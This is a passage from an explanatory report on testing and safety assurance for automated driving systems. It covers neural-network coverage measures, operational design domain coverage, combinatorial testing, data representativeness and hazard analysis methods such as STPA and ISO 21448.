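| Multisection coverage, 10 sections | Every tenth of the range that each neuron covered in training | 98.8% | 62.4% |
| Multisection coverage, 1,000 sections | Every thousandth of that range | 71.2% | 43.5% |
| Boundary coverage | Values above and below that range | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Top-10 coverage | A place for each neuron among the ten most active in its layer | 65.1% | 52.1% |
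| Sign-sign coverage | Pairs of neurons that switch together, as in MC/DC | 24.7% | 27.6% |

One set of images can therefore have 6% or 100% coverage, depending on the measure and its settings. A low score is not always a defect. Usman and colleagues explain that boundary coverage is low here because the test images closely resemble the training images. To raise it, developers would have to add unusual inputs, which might be worthwhile but would make the tests less representative.

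Sign-sign coverage is the criterion most similar to MC/DC. Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Two inputs cover a pair of neurons if, from one input to the other, the earlier neuron switches on or off, every other neuron in its layer keeps its sign, and the later neuron also switches. This is meant to show that the earlier neuron independently affects the later one.

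Sun and colleagues' own example shows how far this criterion is from MC/DC. They compare the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) in the toy network. h₁ switches off, h₂ and h₃ keep their signs, and k₁ switches off, so the inputs cover the pair h₁ and k₁. But h₂ also rises from 0 to 2, which the criterion ignores because it doesn't count as a change of sign. The weight between h₂ and k₁ is −7, so this rise contributes −14 to k₁ and is the only reason k₁ switches off. If h₂ had stayed at 0, switching off h₁ would have lowered the sum in k₁ from 0.8 to 0, which is not a change of sign by the paper's definition. In a Boolean decision, a condition that keeps its value can't cause the outcome to change. Sun and colleagues recognise that signs leave out part of a network's behaviour, and they define three further variants that also consider how much values change.

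A different approach gives up counting neurons one at a time. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, propose a measure called NLC, which looks at how the values in each layer spread out and vary together across the tests:

NLC = Σₗ (1 ÷ mₗ²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

Here mₗ is the number of neurons in layer l, and cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the covariance of two neurons in that layer, which is large when their values vary widely and together. A hundred near-copies of one photograph add little to the covariance, because each neuron's value barely changes from one copy to the next.

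NLC needs no threshold, but it has no maximum, so it can't be read as a proportion. For the first two inputs of the toy network, it is about 6.7. Yuan and colleagues measured how much the same 10,000 test images added to NLC beyond the training data. The result was 1.03 for one image classifier and 404 for another. NLC can be used to rank two sets of tests on one network, but not to determine how much remains untested.

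### Why a neuron is not like a branch

Neuron coverage borrows its appeal from code coverage, so it matters whether the reasons for measuring code coverage still hold.

A branch in a program usually exists because a programmer decided that some case, such as a wet road, needed different treatment. An engineer who finds the branch untested can look for that decision. No one decided that a network should have a particular neuron or what it should do, and training set its weights along with millions of others. If no test activates the neuron, the engineer has no requirement to look up, so neuron coverage can't be used for the main purpose that code coverage has in DO-178C.

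A neuron that stays inactive during testing could suggest that a kind of test image is missing, but only if someone had first established what the neuron responds to. If it responded only to wheelchairs, for example, its inactivity would suggest that the tests contained no wheelchairs. Researchers have found neurons that respond to recognisable features, and early work on neuron coverage assumed that each neuron encodes one. However, Yuan and colleagues argue that the neurons in a layer process features jointly, in ways that remain very hard to disentangle. Even if the neuron's feature were known, its inactivity could not reveal a kind of pedestrian that the network had never learned to represent.

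Code coverage also relies on the fact that a statement either runs or doesn't. Neurons have continuous values, so the tester has to choose a threshold for counting them as active. A neuron below the threshold can still influence the result. With a threshold of 5, k₁ counts as inactive when its value is 3, but it still passes that 3 to the next layer.

A mistake in a line of code can do harm only when that line runs, so running every line is at least a necessary step towards finding every mistake. A network's mistakes usually come from the combined effect of many weights rather than from one neuron. Usman and colleagues point out that almost every test exercises almost every neuron, and correct and wrong answers differ in the neurons' values. Activating each neuron once is therefore a very easy criterion to meet.

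Finally, a programmer who finds a misplaced bracket in ordinary code can move it and leave the rest of the program alone, but developers usually respond to a network's errors by retraining it on more examples. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) note in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* that the retrained network can be like a new one, so the developers have to measure its coverage again.

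Neuron coverage could still be a good indicator, even without a good explanation for why it would be, but only experiments can settle whether it is.

### Early results on image networks

The first problem found with neuron coverage was that it reaches its maximum quickly. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon (2019) found that two inputs were enough for 100% neuron coverage on LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, with a threshold of zero. Sekhon found many more problem inputs after coverage had reached 100% by looking for disagreement between networks trained for the same task. This method misses errors that all the networks share and sometimes flags correct answers.

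Sekhon proposed counting combinations of three neurons instead, two in one layer and one in the next. On average across three digit-reading networks, 550 deliberately chosen inputs covered 98.5% of the neurons but only 31% of these combinations. That solves the problem of early saturation, but a measure that is harder to satisfy is not necessarily better at revealing errors.

Sun and colleagues tried to show that their MC/DC-like measures find errors. They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and generated pairs of inputs to satisfy sign-sign coverage. Between 6% and 19% of the pairs contained an adversarial example, which is an input that the network misclassifies because of a very small change. Slight changes to about half the pixels also made a larger network label a traffic light "lipstick". However, for the small networks, the search for pairs also kept the two inputs as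 close together as possible, which is a good way to find adversarial examples even without coverage. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the search.

Dong and colleagues then tested whether coverage was related to robustness, meaning a network's resistance to such changes. They trained 25 image classifiers and retrained each one three times with adversarial examples, which produced 100 networks and took more than 6,100 hours of computing on graphics processors. One of their measures of robustness, the CLEVER score, estimates the smallest change to an image that can alter the network's answer. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this score, between −0.16 and −0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust.

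Dong and colleagues applied the same standard test images to every network trained on a given dataset, so differences in coverage came from the networks, not from how thoroughly each was tested. Usman and colleagues later suggested that developers could choose a network for its high coverage score, and this finding counts against doing so. It is weaker evidence on whether a set of tests with higher coverage finds more errors.

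In a second comparison, closer to what developers do, Dong and colleagues added adversarial examples to the tests and measured how much coverage rose. They then checked whether larger increases in coverage went with larger gains in robustness after retraining. They found no such relationship for any coverage measure, and a negative relationship for one measure on one dataset. Results also varied between families of networks, and one often showed the opposite pattern to the others.

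Yuan and colleagues tested whether coverage can at least distinguish varied tests from repetitive ones. They compared 10,000 ordinary test images with 100,000 near-copies made by adding faint noise to 100 originals. A measure of diversity should give the ordinary images a higher score, but most existing measures scored the near-copies higher. On one network, the ordinary images added 2.15 percentage points to the neuron coverage reached by the training data, at a threshold of 0.75, while the near-copies added 4.54. The larger number of images had raised the scores, much as the size of a test set had inflated the apparent value of code coverage. NLC ranked the sets correctly, with 1.03 for the ordinary images and 0.47 for the near-copies.

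NLC also rose sharply for adversarial examples, which Yuan and colleagues took as a sign that it reflects a test set's ability to reveal faults. They checked this with altered images that the network still classified correctly, and NLC stayed low. But the check used 1,000 images, compared with about 49,000 adversarial examples. A fairer test would use equal numbers of each.

### The 2026 study of language models

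*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in sizes from 110 million to 7 billion parameters. The main tasks involved classifying text, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing.

The experiment used 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, 5,000 altered versions that left the model's answer unchanged, and 5,000 altered versions that made it wrong. In one example, changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed the answer. If coverage responds to errors, the versions that made the answer wrong should raise it much more than the versions that left the answer unchanged.

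The erroneous texts added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless ones (the average is given as 0.28% elsewhere in the results). For one group of models, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless texts and by 22.1 with the erroneous ones. The difference is probably real, since it was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons that Ren and colleagues tested, but it is far too small for a tester to use. Almost all of the increase came from adding unfamiliar text of any kind.

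Coverage was much better at tracking variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two sets of near-copies, one the same size and one larger. If coverage tracks variety, the originals should score highest and the smaller set of near-copies lowest. This order held in 26 of 33 combinations of measure, setting and model for classification, and in 44 of 56 when they included translation and summarisation. Boundary coverage produced this order every time. On one model it was 45% for the original texts, 36% for the larger set of near-copies and 26% for the smaller one.

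NLC, which had done best on images, did worst here. NLC and a variant of it produced the expected order in only three of six classification cases. The older measures did not simply rise with the number of tests, as they had in the earlier study. The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain these results. For example, they used different kinds of data, and Yuan and colleagues counted only the coverage that the tests added to that of the training data. For now, developers can't assume that a measure that tracks diversity in one kind of network will do so in another.

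Ren and colleagues also examined category diversity, or how evenly the tests cover the possible answers. They compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split equally between two. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. This is a good result, but it has limited use when the tests are already labelled, because anyone can count the categories directly. Coverage could help developers choose which unlabelled examples to pay people to label.

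Coverage can also guide a search for new tests. Ren and colleagues changed 1,000 texts at random, kept the changed versions that raised coverage, and used them as starting points for further changes. The table shows how many of 10,000 generated texts made the models give a wrong answer.

| How the search chose texts to develop further | Wrong answers per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1,589 |
| By neuron coverage | 1,604 |
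| By boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| By coverage above the training range only | 1,801 |
| By all three | 2,045 |

Combining the three measures raised the rate by 4.56 percentage points, a relative increase of more than a quarter. The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, but nothing in its results supports that figure. Search guided by plain neuron coverage found only 15 more errors than random changes, a difference that chance could easily produce. The combined search took about four and a half minutes longer for classification and more than two hours longer for translation and summarisation. That extra time is small for a safety-critical component, so guided search may be worth using. However, its value lies in the errors it finds, which the developers could report without mentioning the coverage score.

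### What a high score supports

Suppose the developers of a pedestrian detector have two test sets of the same size, and one has clearly higher coverage by the same measure and settings. If someone has checked that the measure tracks variety in their kind of network, the developers have some reason to think that the set with higher coverage has more varied images. In a safety case, this would be backing evidence. If the detector misses 3% of pedestrians in the test, varied images make it less likely that the figure comes from thousands of near-copies of a few easy scenes.

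A high neuron coverage score may reflect the wrong kind of variety, because the score doesn't give more weight to differences that matter for safety. A network can respond differently to brick walls, hedges and parked vans, so photographs with many backgrounds might activate a large share of its neurons even if every pedestrian in them is an upright adult and none uses a wheelchair.

High neuron coverage is not evidence that dangerous errors are absent, because the calculation uses only the values inside the network and not the correct answers. ResNet20 had 100% neuron coverage on its test images but classified only 68.7% of them correctly. A developer who reported only the coverage would have omitted that the network was wrong on nearly a third of the images.

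The older measures remain fully useful for the ordinary code around a network. For example, engineers can trace each branch of SMIRK's hand-written plausibility rules to a requirement and use MC/DC on the decisions in them. They would learn more about the detector itself from a list of the conditions in which it has to work, because an empty entry for "wheelchair user at dusk" shows which photographs they still need to take.

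## Testing the range of operating conditions

An operational design domain (ODD) often starts as a phrase such as "rural roads in daylight". To measure how much of it their tests cover, developers first have to break it down into attributes, such as weather and road type, and list the values each attribute can take.

### Turning an ODD into a list

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) sorts ODD attributes into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (traffic and the car itself). This British specification informed the international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), which sets requirements for the hierarchy of attributes and the format of an ODD but does not cover how to test the attributes. BSI's *Operational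 design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023* (2025) gives guidance on applying the standard.

One of Khastgir's examples is a checklist for a car that may use motorways but not minor roads, and needs at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide. Khastgir warns that a checklist can miss dependencies, such as a rule that the car may use motorways only when it isn't raining. Such rules change the number of combinations to test. With three types of road and four levels of rain, including none, this rule removes three of the 12 combinations and leaves nine.

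ASAM, an organisation that writes standards for vehicle development, released the OpenODD format in April 2025. ASAM (2025) describes it as a way to write rules that include or exclude conditions from an operational design domain (ODD) so that both people and computers can read them. In an earlier concept paper, ASAM required ODD descriptions to be measurable and verifiable, and hoped they would help developers test the borders of an ODD as well as its interior.

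Burton and colleagues object that lists like these leave out how an attribute affects the system's behaviour. Fog can hide a pedestrian from a camera while barely affecting a radar, but the entry for fog would be the same for both. Khastgir's specification treats all attributes as equally important, which is reasonable for a shared vocabulary but becomes a problem when someone turns the list into a score. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) proposes an "ODD Coverage Score" for methods that generate test scenarios. The score is the equally weighted average of ratings on six dimensions, each from 0.10 to 1.00. A method rated lowest for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and highest on the other five dimensions, would still score 85 out of 100.

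Developers can partly answer the objection by varying one attribute at a time, measuring how much the error rate changes, and concentrating their tests on the attributes that change it most. This method won't reveal attributes that cause errors only in combination.

### Covering every pair of values

Suppose a team wants to test a pedestrian detector on five attributes (light, weather, pedestrian type, clothing and road), each with four values. This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and each further attribute with four values would quadruple that number.

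The team could aim to cover every pair of values instead. Five attributes form 10 pairs of attributes, and each of these has 16 pairs of values, for a total of 160. One test covers 10 of the 160, so the team needs at least 16 tests. Sixteen are enough if the team chooses them well:

| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 111 | 222 | 333 | 444 |
| Dusk | 234 | 143 | 412 | 321 |
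| Night with street lights | 342 | 431 | 124 | 213 |
| Night without street lights | 423 | 314 | 241 | 132 |

The first digit stands for the pedestrian (1 = adult, 2 = child, 3 = wheelchair user, 4 = person pushing a bicycle), the second for the clothing (1 = bright, 2 = dark, 3 = patterned, 4 = reflective) and the third for the road (1 = straight, 2 = bend, 3 = hilltop, 4 = junction). For example, 314 is a wheelchair user in bright clothing at a junction.

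These 16 tests run only 1.6% of the combinations but cover all 160 pairs. Sixteen combinations picked at random would cover about 103 pairs on average. The tests cover only 160 of the 640 triples, or 25%. One triple they miss is a child in dark clothing at night without street lights, although they include each pair within it: a child in dark clothing by day, a child in reflective clothing at night without street lights, and someone in dark clothing pushing a bicycle at night without street lights. A detector that failed only when all three conditions occurred together would pass every test.

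*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) gives the general formula for a data set D:

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| ÷ |Uᵗ|

Here Dᵗ is the set of combinations of t values that appear in the data, and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones. For the 16 tests, coverage is 100% at t = 2, 25% at t = 3 and 1.6% at t = 5.

The main argument for stopping at small values of t comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that most software failures in its studies from 1999 to 2004 involved one or two factors, and nearly all involved six or fewer. If no failure involves more than t factors, testing every combination of t values is in a sense equivalent to testing everything. NIST considers pairs insufficient and recommends covering combinations of four to six values.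 In the example, covering every combination of four values would take at least 256 tests, a quarter of the total.

Pairwise coverage is enough only if no failure depends on three or more attributes, the list includes every attribute that matters, and all situations described by the same values give the same result. The last condition is usually false for a learned component. A detector may find one child in the rain and miss another because of a small difference in posture, so a single successful test of a pair is weak evidence about that pair. NIST's rule comes from conventional software, where a failure often depends on a few explicit conditions in the code. A neural network combines thousands of pixel values, so its failures may not follow the same pattern.

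Combinatorial coverage can also be used to compare two data sets. *Metric Learning* defines a second measure, the share of combinations in one set that are absent from another. If the test images contain 160 pairs and 24 of them never occur in the training images, the share is 15%. A high share means that the detector will face unfamiliar combinations. If the share is zero, the tests can't show how the detector performs on new combinations. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites earlier work in which a data set with greater coverage produced a better model.

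### Why the data also have to be representative

The 16 tests cover every pair but do not resemble ordinary traffic, since four of them take place at night without street lights. Suppose the detector misses every pedestrian in such darkness and none otherwise, and that 2% of real encounters with pedestrians happen in these conditions. It would miss 25% of pedestrians in the tests but about 2% on the road.

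A representative data set can have the opposite weakness. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) considers a component that has to recognise stop signs on public streets in Germany and may miss at most 0.2% of them. Given a representative sample of 100,000 images with stop signs, the component must miss fewer than 149 to support this claim with 99.99% confidence. If heavy snow is so rare that only 100 of the images show it, the component could miss the sign in all 100, and in 48 others, and still pass. The claim about the average would be sound, but a car in a snowy mountain village would repeatedly miss stop signs.

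A safety argument needs representative (or suitably weighted) data to estimate the overall residual risk. It also needs coverage of the operating conditions to show that the risk isn't concentrated in one of them, since the overall estimate can be low even when it is.

Even a representative sample represents only the conditions it came from. Kläs and colleagues consider what happens if the car crosses into France or if Germany redesigns its stop signs. They pessimistically assume that the component always fails outside its intended scope:

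p ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out) + p_out

Here p is the overall chance of a miss, p_test is the upper limit the tests support within the scope, and p_out is the share of use outside it. If p_out is 0.05%, the tests have to support a limit of about 0.15% instead of 0.2%. With 100,000 images, that reduces the misses allowed from 148 to roughly 105. Developers usually can't calculate p_out from data alone, so the result depends partly on expert estimates.

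*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes directly measuring how well the tests match the target operational domain (the conditions in which the system will operate). It treats each combination of operating conditions as a category, estimates how often each category occurs in the tests and in the domain, and compares the two distributions. The target distribution is harder to obtain because nobody has records of where customers will drive before the system is released.

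### What developers check in a data set

AMLAS turns these concerns into requirements on the data used to train and test a learned component. Hawkins and colleagues give examples of each:

| Property | Meaning | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data match the intended use | Camera positions match those on the vehicle, which excludes aerial views | Compare equipment and places with those in use, and justify differences |
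| Completeness | The data cover the listed range of conditions | Images in sunlight, under cloud, under street lights and in headlights | Search systematically for missing combinations |
| Balance | Classes and important features have suitable shares of the data | Enough data from both male and female patients | Count the samples of each class and feature |

They also require accuracy, especially in the labels. In one study they cite, a model made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled disagreements about the labels together instead of by majority vote.

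Checking relevance requires judgement. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, the images come from a different camera from the one on the target car. The developers accept them because the two cameras have identical resolution and comparable performance, but an assessor could reasonably ask how the developers established that the performance is comparable.

Completeness is easier to measure but often impossible to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which gives 16,856 combinations. A check might find no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to identify such gaps and explain why they don't endanger the system. Covering every pair of values, rather than every full combination, would take at least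 344 images, but would rely on the assumptions described above.

A data set that is balanced in one respect can still be unbalanced in another. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the patients in the training data were male. Including equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would not have corrected the imbalance between men and women.

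Balance also conflicts with representativeness. A training set with equal numbers of every road sign helps a network learn the rare ones, but real roads have far more speed limit signs than wildlife warnings. Hawkins's independent team adds difficult images for final verification, which makes the test set less representative. These images may reveal weaknesses that ordinary driving would seldom expose, but developers can't report the average score on such a set as expected road performance.

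### Coverage of recorded traffic

Cars meet sequences of events as well as static conditions, and many developers derive their tests from recordings of traffic. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, separate two questions: whether the collected scenarios cover the ODD, and whether they cover everything relevant in the recordings. For the first, they sort scenarios into categories, such as another car cutting in, and attach tags, such as "truck". They then calculate:

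coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and the sum runs over every tag and category. Scenarios beyond the first n for a given tag and category add nothing to the sum, so thousands of common scenarios can't compensate for a missing one.

They tested this on over 40,000 km of driving that drones had filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each of almost 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated car, and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories with 18 tags. Every combination of tag and category had at least 10 examples, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, coverage calculated from their published counts is 96.6%. One combination, in which the car changed lane in front of another vehicle while a vehicle nearby moved to the right, had only 12 examples. None of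 the 18 tags concerned weather or light, so even 100% coverage would not show that the data included rain.

For the second question, de Gelder and colleagues found that about 75% of the recorded time belonged to at least one scenario. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead raised this to 100% without any new data. They warn that a category as vague as "driving on motorway" would also help to reach 100%, and that software can inflate the score by detecting scenarios where there are none.

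Another measure was the share of nearby vehicles that played a main part in some scenario. It reached 100% only for vehicles at most 10 metres ahead in the same lane. It was much lower when the count included vehicles behind the car, because only one of the 10 categories had a main participant who could stay behind it throughout. This explanation is more useful than the percentage, since it shows developers which categories to add. But adding a rare category tends to lower coverage on the first question, because the category will have few examples of each tag.

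*What Did I Learn?* (2025) applies the first kind of coverage to the training data of a learned route planner, and proposes counting the examples of each road context. Such counts are difficult to compare between studies because researchers define "scene", "situation" and "scenario" inconsistently, according to earlier work cited in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026). As a result, 100% coverage may mean different things for two databases.

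### Whether the recordings contain every type of scenario

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, estimate how much traffic developers have to record before they can stop looking for new types of scenario. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many football stickers someone must buy to complete a set. Suppose an unknown type makes up a proportion p of all scenarios. The chance that it never appears in S independent samples is:

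(1 − p)^S

If p is 1 in 10,000, this chance falls to 1% after about 46,050 samples. Hauer and colleagues ran simulations that also required every known type to appear, which took 46,561 samples for an invented list of 45 motorway types. In the example, the list came from 50,000 samples, so by this criterion the developers could stop sampling.

For a type ten times rarer, the simulations gave 512,982 samples, and the developers would have to continue. The formula gives only about 460,500, and the known types are too common to explain the difference, so the simulated figure is probably too high. Known types do increase the number of samples needed when some of them are rare. For a city list with 15 types that each occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000 scenarios, finding every type, including a new one at 1 in 10,000, took 63,862 samples.

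Hauer and colleagues conclude from the motorway example that, with 99% probability, no unknown scenario type exists with a frequency of at least 1 in 10,000. The calculation supports a weaker statement, that if such a type existed, there would be a 99% chance of having seen it. It also assumes that samples are independent, but consecutive scenarios from one drive share the same road and weather. Hauer and colleagues also point out that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Three of their four lists are invented, so the experiment illustrates the method but does not show how many types real traffic contains.

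Developers also have to choose how rare a type of scenario must be before they can ignore it. If a fleet meets 10 million scenarios a day, a type that makes up 1 in 100,000 of them will occur about 100 times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the cars respond.

Recording a type of scenario does not mean that a system has been tested in it. Hauer and colleagues describe a test in which a car changes lanes into a gap between two others. One version of the software leaves too little distance and fails. A more cautious version doesn't change lanes at all, so the same test doesn't check how it changes lanes. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, and that every new system needs new test cases. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems* describes a method for evaluating test cases by how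 frequent, critical and complex their scenarios are, and by how well they cover the operational domain.

### Missing attributes, wide bins and simulators

Leaving an attribute off the list inflates coverage, as the missing hazard did for the insulin pump. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that methods which group scenarios into clusters achieve coverage only if their feature list is complete. Suppose the team with the 16 tests later realises that the state of the camera lens matters, and adds it as an attribute with four values: clean, dusty, wet and scratched. If every test used a clean lens, the tests now cover 180 of 240 pairs, and coverage falls from 100% to 75%.

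Recordings from varied places give some protection against overlooked attributes, because they can include conditions that nobody listed, such as dirty lenses and worn road surfaces. In a simulator, an attribute that nobody thought of normally stays the same in every test. This is another reason to combine planned tests with a representative sample, although the sample may contain too few examples of the missing attribute for anyone to notice its effect.

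Broad values cause a similar problem. In Khastgir's specification, an animal is a type of road user, so a test with a deer would cover "animal" even if the car later meets a kangaroo. Continuous attributes have to be divided into bins, and some bins are very wide. Khastgir defines day as more than 2,000 lux, night as less than 1 lux, and low light as everything in between. A test at 1,500 lux would cover low light, although the detector might fail at 5 lux. Heavy rain has the same problem because it ranges from 7.6 to 50 millimetres per hour.

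Hawkins and colleagues require an argument for the levels that developers choose. Narrower bins help, but they multiply the combinations to test. If more rain always makes detection harder, the team can test at the upper edge of the bin and infer that lighter rain is safe too. But the effect of glare depends on the angle of the sun, and the worst angle may lie in the middle of a bin, so the team would do better to vary the angle gradually and record where the detector starts to fail.

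The team can run all 1,024 combinations in a simulator, but this fully covers only simulated conditions. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to identify the differences between simulation and reality and show that they don't matter for safety. The team can check this by repeating some of the tests on a track. If 16 randomly chosen combinations gave the same verdict in simulation and on the track, the team could be 95% confident that the simulator was wrong about no more than 17% of combinations, or about 175 of the 1,024. Until the team has better evidence, it should report simulated and real-road coverage separately.

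Test failures in a simulator are often useful even when its realism is uncertain, because engineers can try to reproduce them on a track, but passes are harder to use. For example, Hawkins's stop-sign detector passed at simulated haze levels up to 0.5, but Khastgir's specification measures fog by visibility in metres. The vehicle team can't turn the result into a rule about when the car may drive until someone establishes what visibility a haze of 0.5 corresponds to.

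## Whether the list of hazards is complete

SMIRK's developers listed two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and braking for something that isn't one. A car might stop correctly for a pedestrian and then drive off while that person is still crossing in front of it. Neither listed hazard clearly describes this, so evidence that fully covers both might not include a test for it. Similarly, the insulin pump's hazard log left out allergic reactions until its developers learned about them.

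In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object that the terminology in industry safety standards emphasises the risk from identified hazards and assumes that a human supervises the vehicle. In a driverless car, no one on board can step in when the developers have overlooked a hazard.

### How engineers draw up the list

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through the components one at a time, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects on the whole system. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse" to each function and discusses what each deviation could cause. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts draw a diagram of what controls what, then ask whether each command could be dangerous if the controller gave it, withheld it, mistimed it, or applied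 it for too long or too briefly.

FMEA and STPA tend to find different hazards. An FMEA of a pedestrian detector would probably include a dirty camera lens. It could easily leave out the car driving off too early, because that can happen without any component failing. An analyst using STPA would find this hazard by asking when the command "drive on" is unsafe. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), STPA is based on the view that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed. The Warsaw landing fits this description.

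Each method is systematic only relative to its starting point. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA. For every command in the control diagram, the tool creates a slot for each of the four kinds of unsafe command, and the model must fill the slot or explain why that kind doesn't apply. They call this completeness by construction. But the language model also draws the control diagram. If it leaves out the remote operator, for example, the tool creates no slots for that operator's mistakes.

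Once a hazard is on the list, engineers rate it, and a bad rating can be almost as harmful as an omission. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that they score exposure (how often the situation arises) from 0 to 4, severity from 0 to 3, and controllability (how hard it would be for an average driver to avoid the harm) from 0 to 3. If none of the scores is zero, their sum determines the ASIL. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A. For lower totals, ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management, so a hazard wrongly scored below 7 gets none of the standard's safety measures.

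*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) warns that relying only on experts' knowledge may lead developers to miss scenarios. It also found that more structured alternatives had not yet been shown to cover every relevant scenario for future automated vehicles.

### Comparing what different analysts find

One check on a list is to have two teams analyse the same system separately and compare their results. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish live in a lake. If the teams find a and b hazards, and m of these are the same, then:

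total number of hazards ≈ (a × b) ÷ m

Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are still missing. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If both teams learned from the same textbook, they might share 14 hazards. They would then have found 21 out of an estimated 21.4, and their combined list would look almost complete because both teams had missed the same hazards.

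Comparing lists of hazards also requires deciding when two entries describe the same hazard. When Tetteh and colleagues first compared analyses from different language models, their software matched entries by identifier and reported 100% disagreement, because the models had given the same controllers different names. Matching entries by shared words worked better, but the match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than with a method that compared meanings.

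The tool's results also depended on the model. Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design and checked how many of 29 safety principles appeared in the output. The output contained 26 with a strong pair of models and 15 with a weaker pair. The check looked for particular wording, so it may have missed principles that were phrased differently. Across models from five vendors, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. Some of that range may reflect differences between the systems, but the length of a list is clearly not evidence that it is complete.

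*SAFARI*, a benchmark that Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built from 3,000 hazard cases in industrial car projects, compares language models with certified safety engineers. Nine models received a malfunction and a traffic situation, and had to describe what could happen, identify who was at risk and rate the danger. With three worked examples, the models scored between 0.96 and 1.00 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk. The best score for describing how the situation would lead to the hazardous event was 0.20.

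The models were also poor at rating the danger. The most accurate one assigned the right level in 53% of cases. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made a serious mistake more common. They rated 41.0% of hazards at ASIL A to C as needing only quality management, up from 14.9%. Wu and colleagues conclude that such models are better suited to exploring hazards and helping with documentation than to assessing risk on their own. Newer models may do better. Every case in the benchmark involves the same malfunction, unintended drive force, which the models are told about in advance, so the results don't show whether a model would notice that a malfunction is missing from a list.

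### ISO 21448 and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the companion standard on hazards without a malfunction, explicitly allows for scenarios that nobody has thought of. It divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown to the developers | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A scenario is hazardous if it causes the system to behave hazardously. Developers aim to shrink area 2, the known hazardous scenarios, and area 3, the unknown ones. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes minimising area 3 as the goal of the standard, which covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Developers can shrink area 2 by improving the system or restricting its use. To shrink area 3, they first have to discover the scenarios in it.

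Much of the search concerns triggering conditions, circumstances that expose a weakness of the system and lead to hazardous behaviour. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes the chain of causes for a learned component. For example, gaps in the training data leave the model with a weakness, which certain inputs turn into an error. If later checks fail to catch the error, the system may act unsafely. Low sun might be the triggering condition for a detector that handles glare badly. An annex to ISO 21448 illustrates how to search for such conditions with STPA, and *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) applies this method to an autonomous vehicle.

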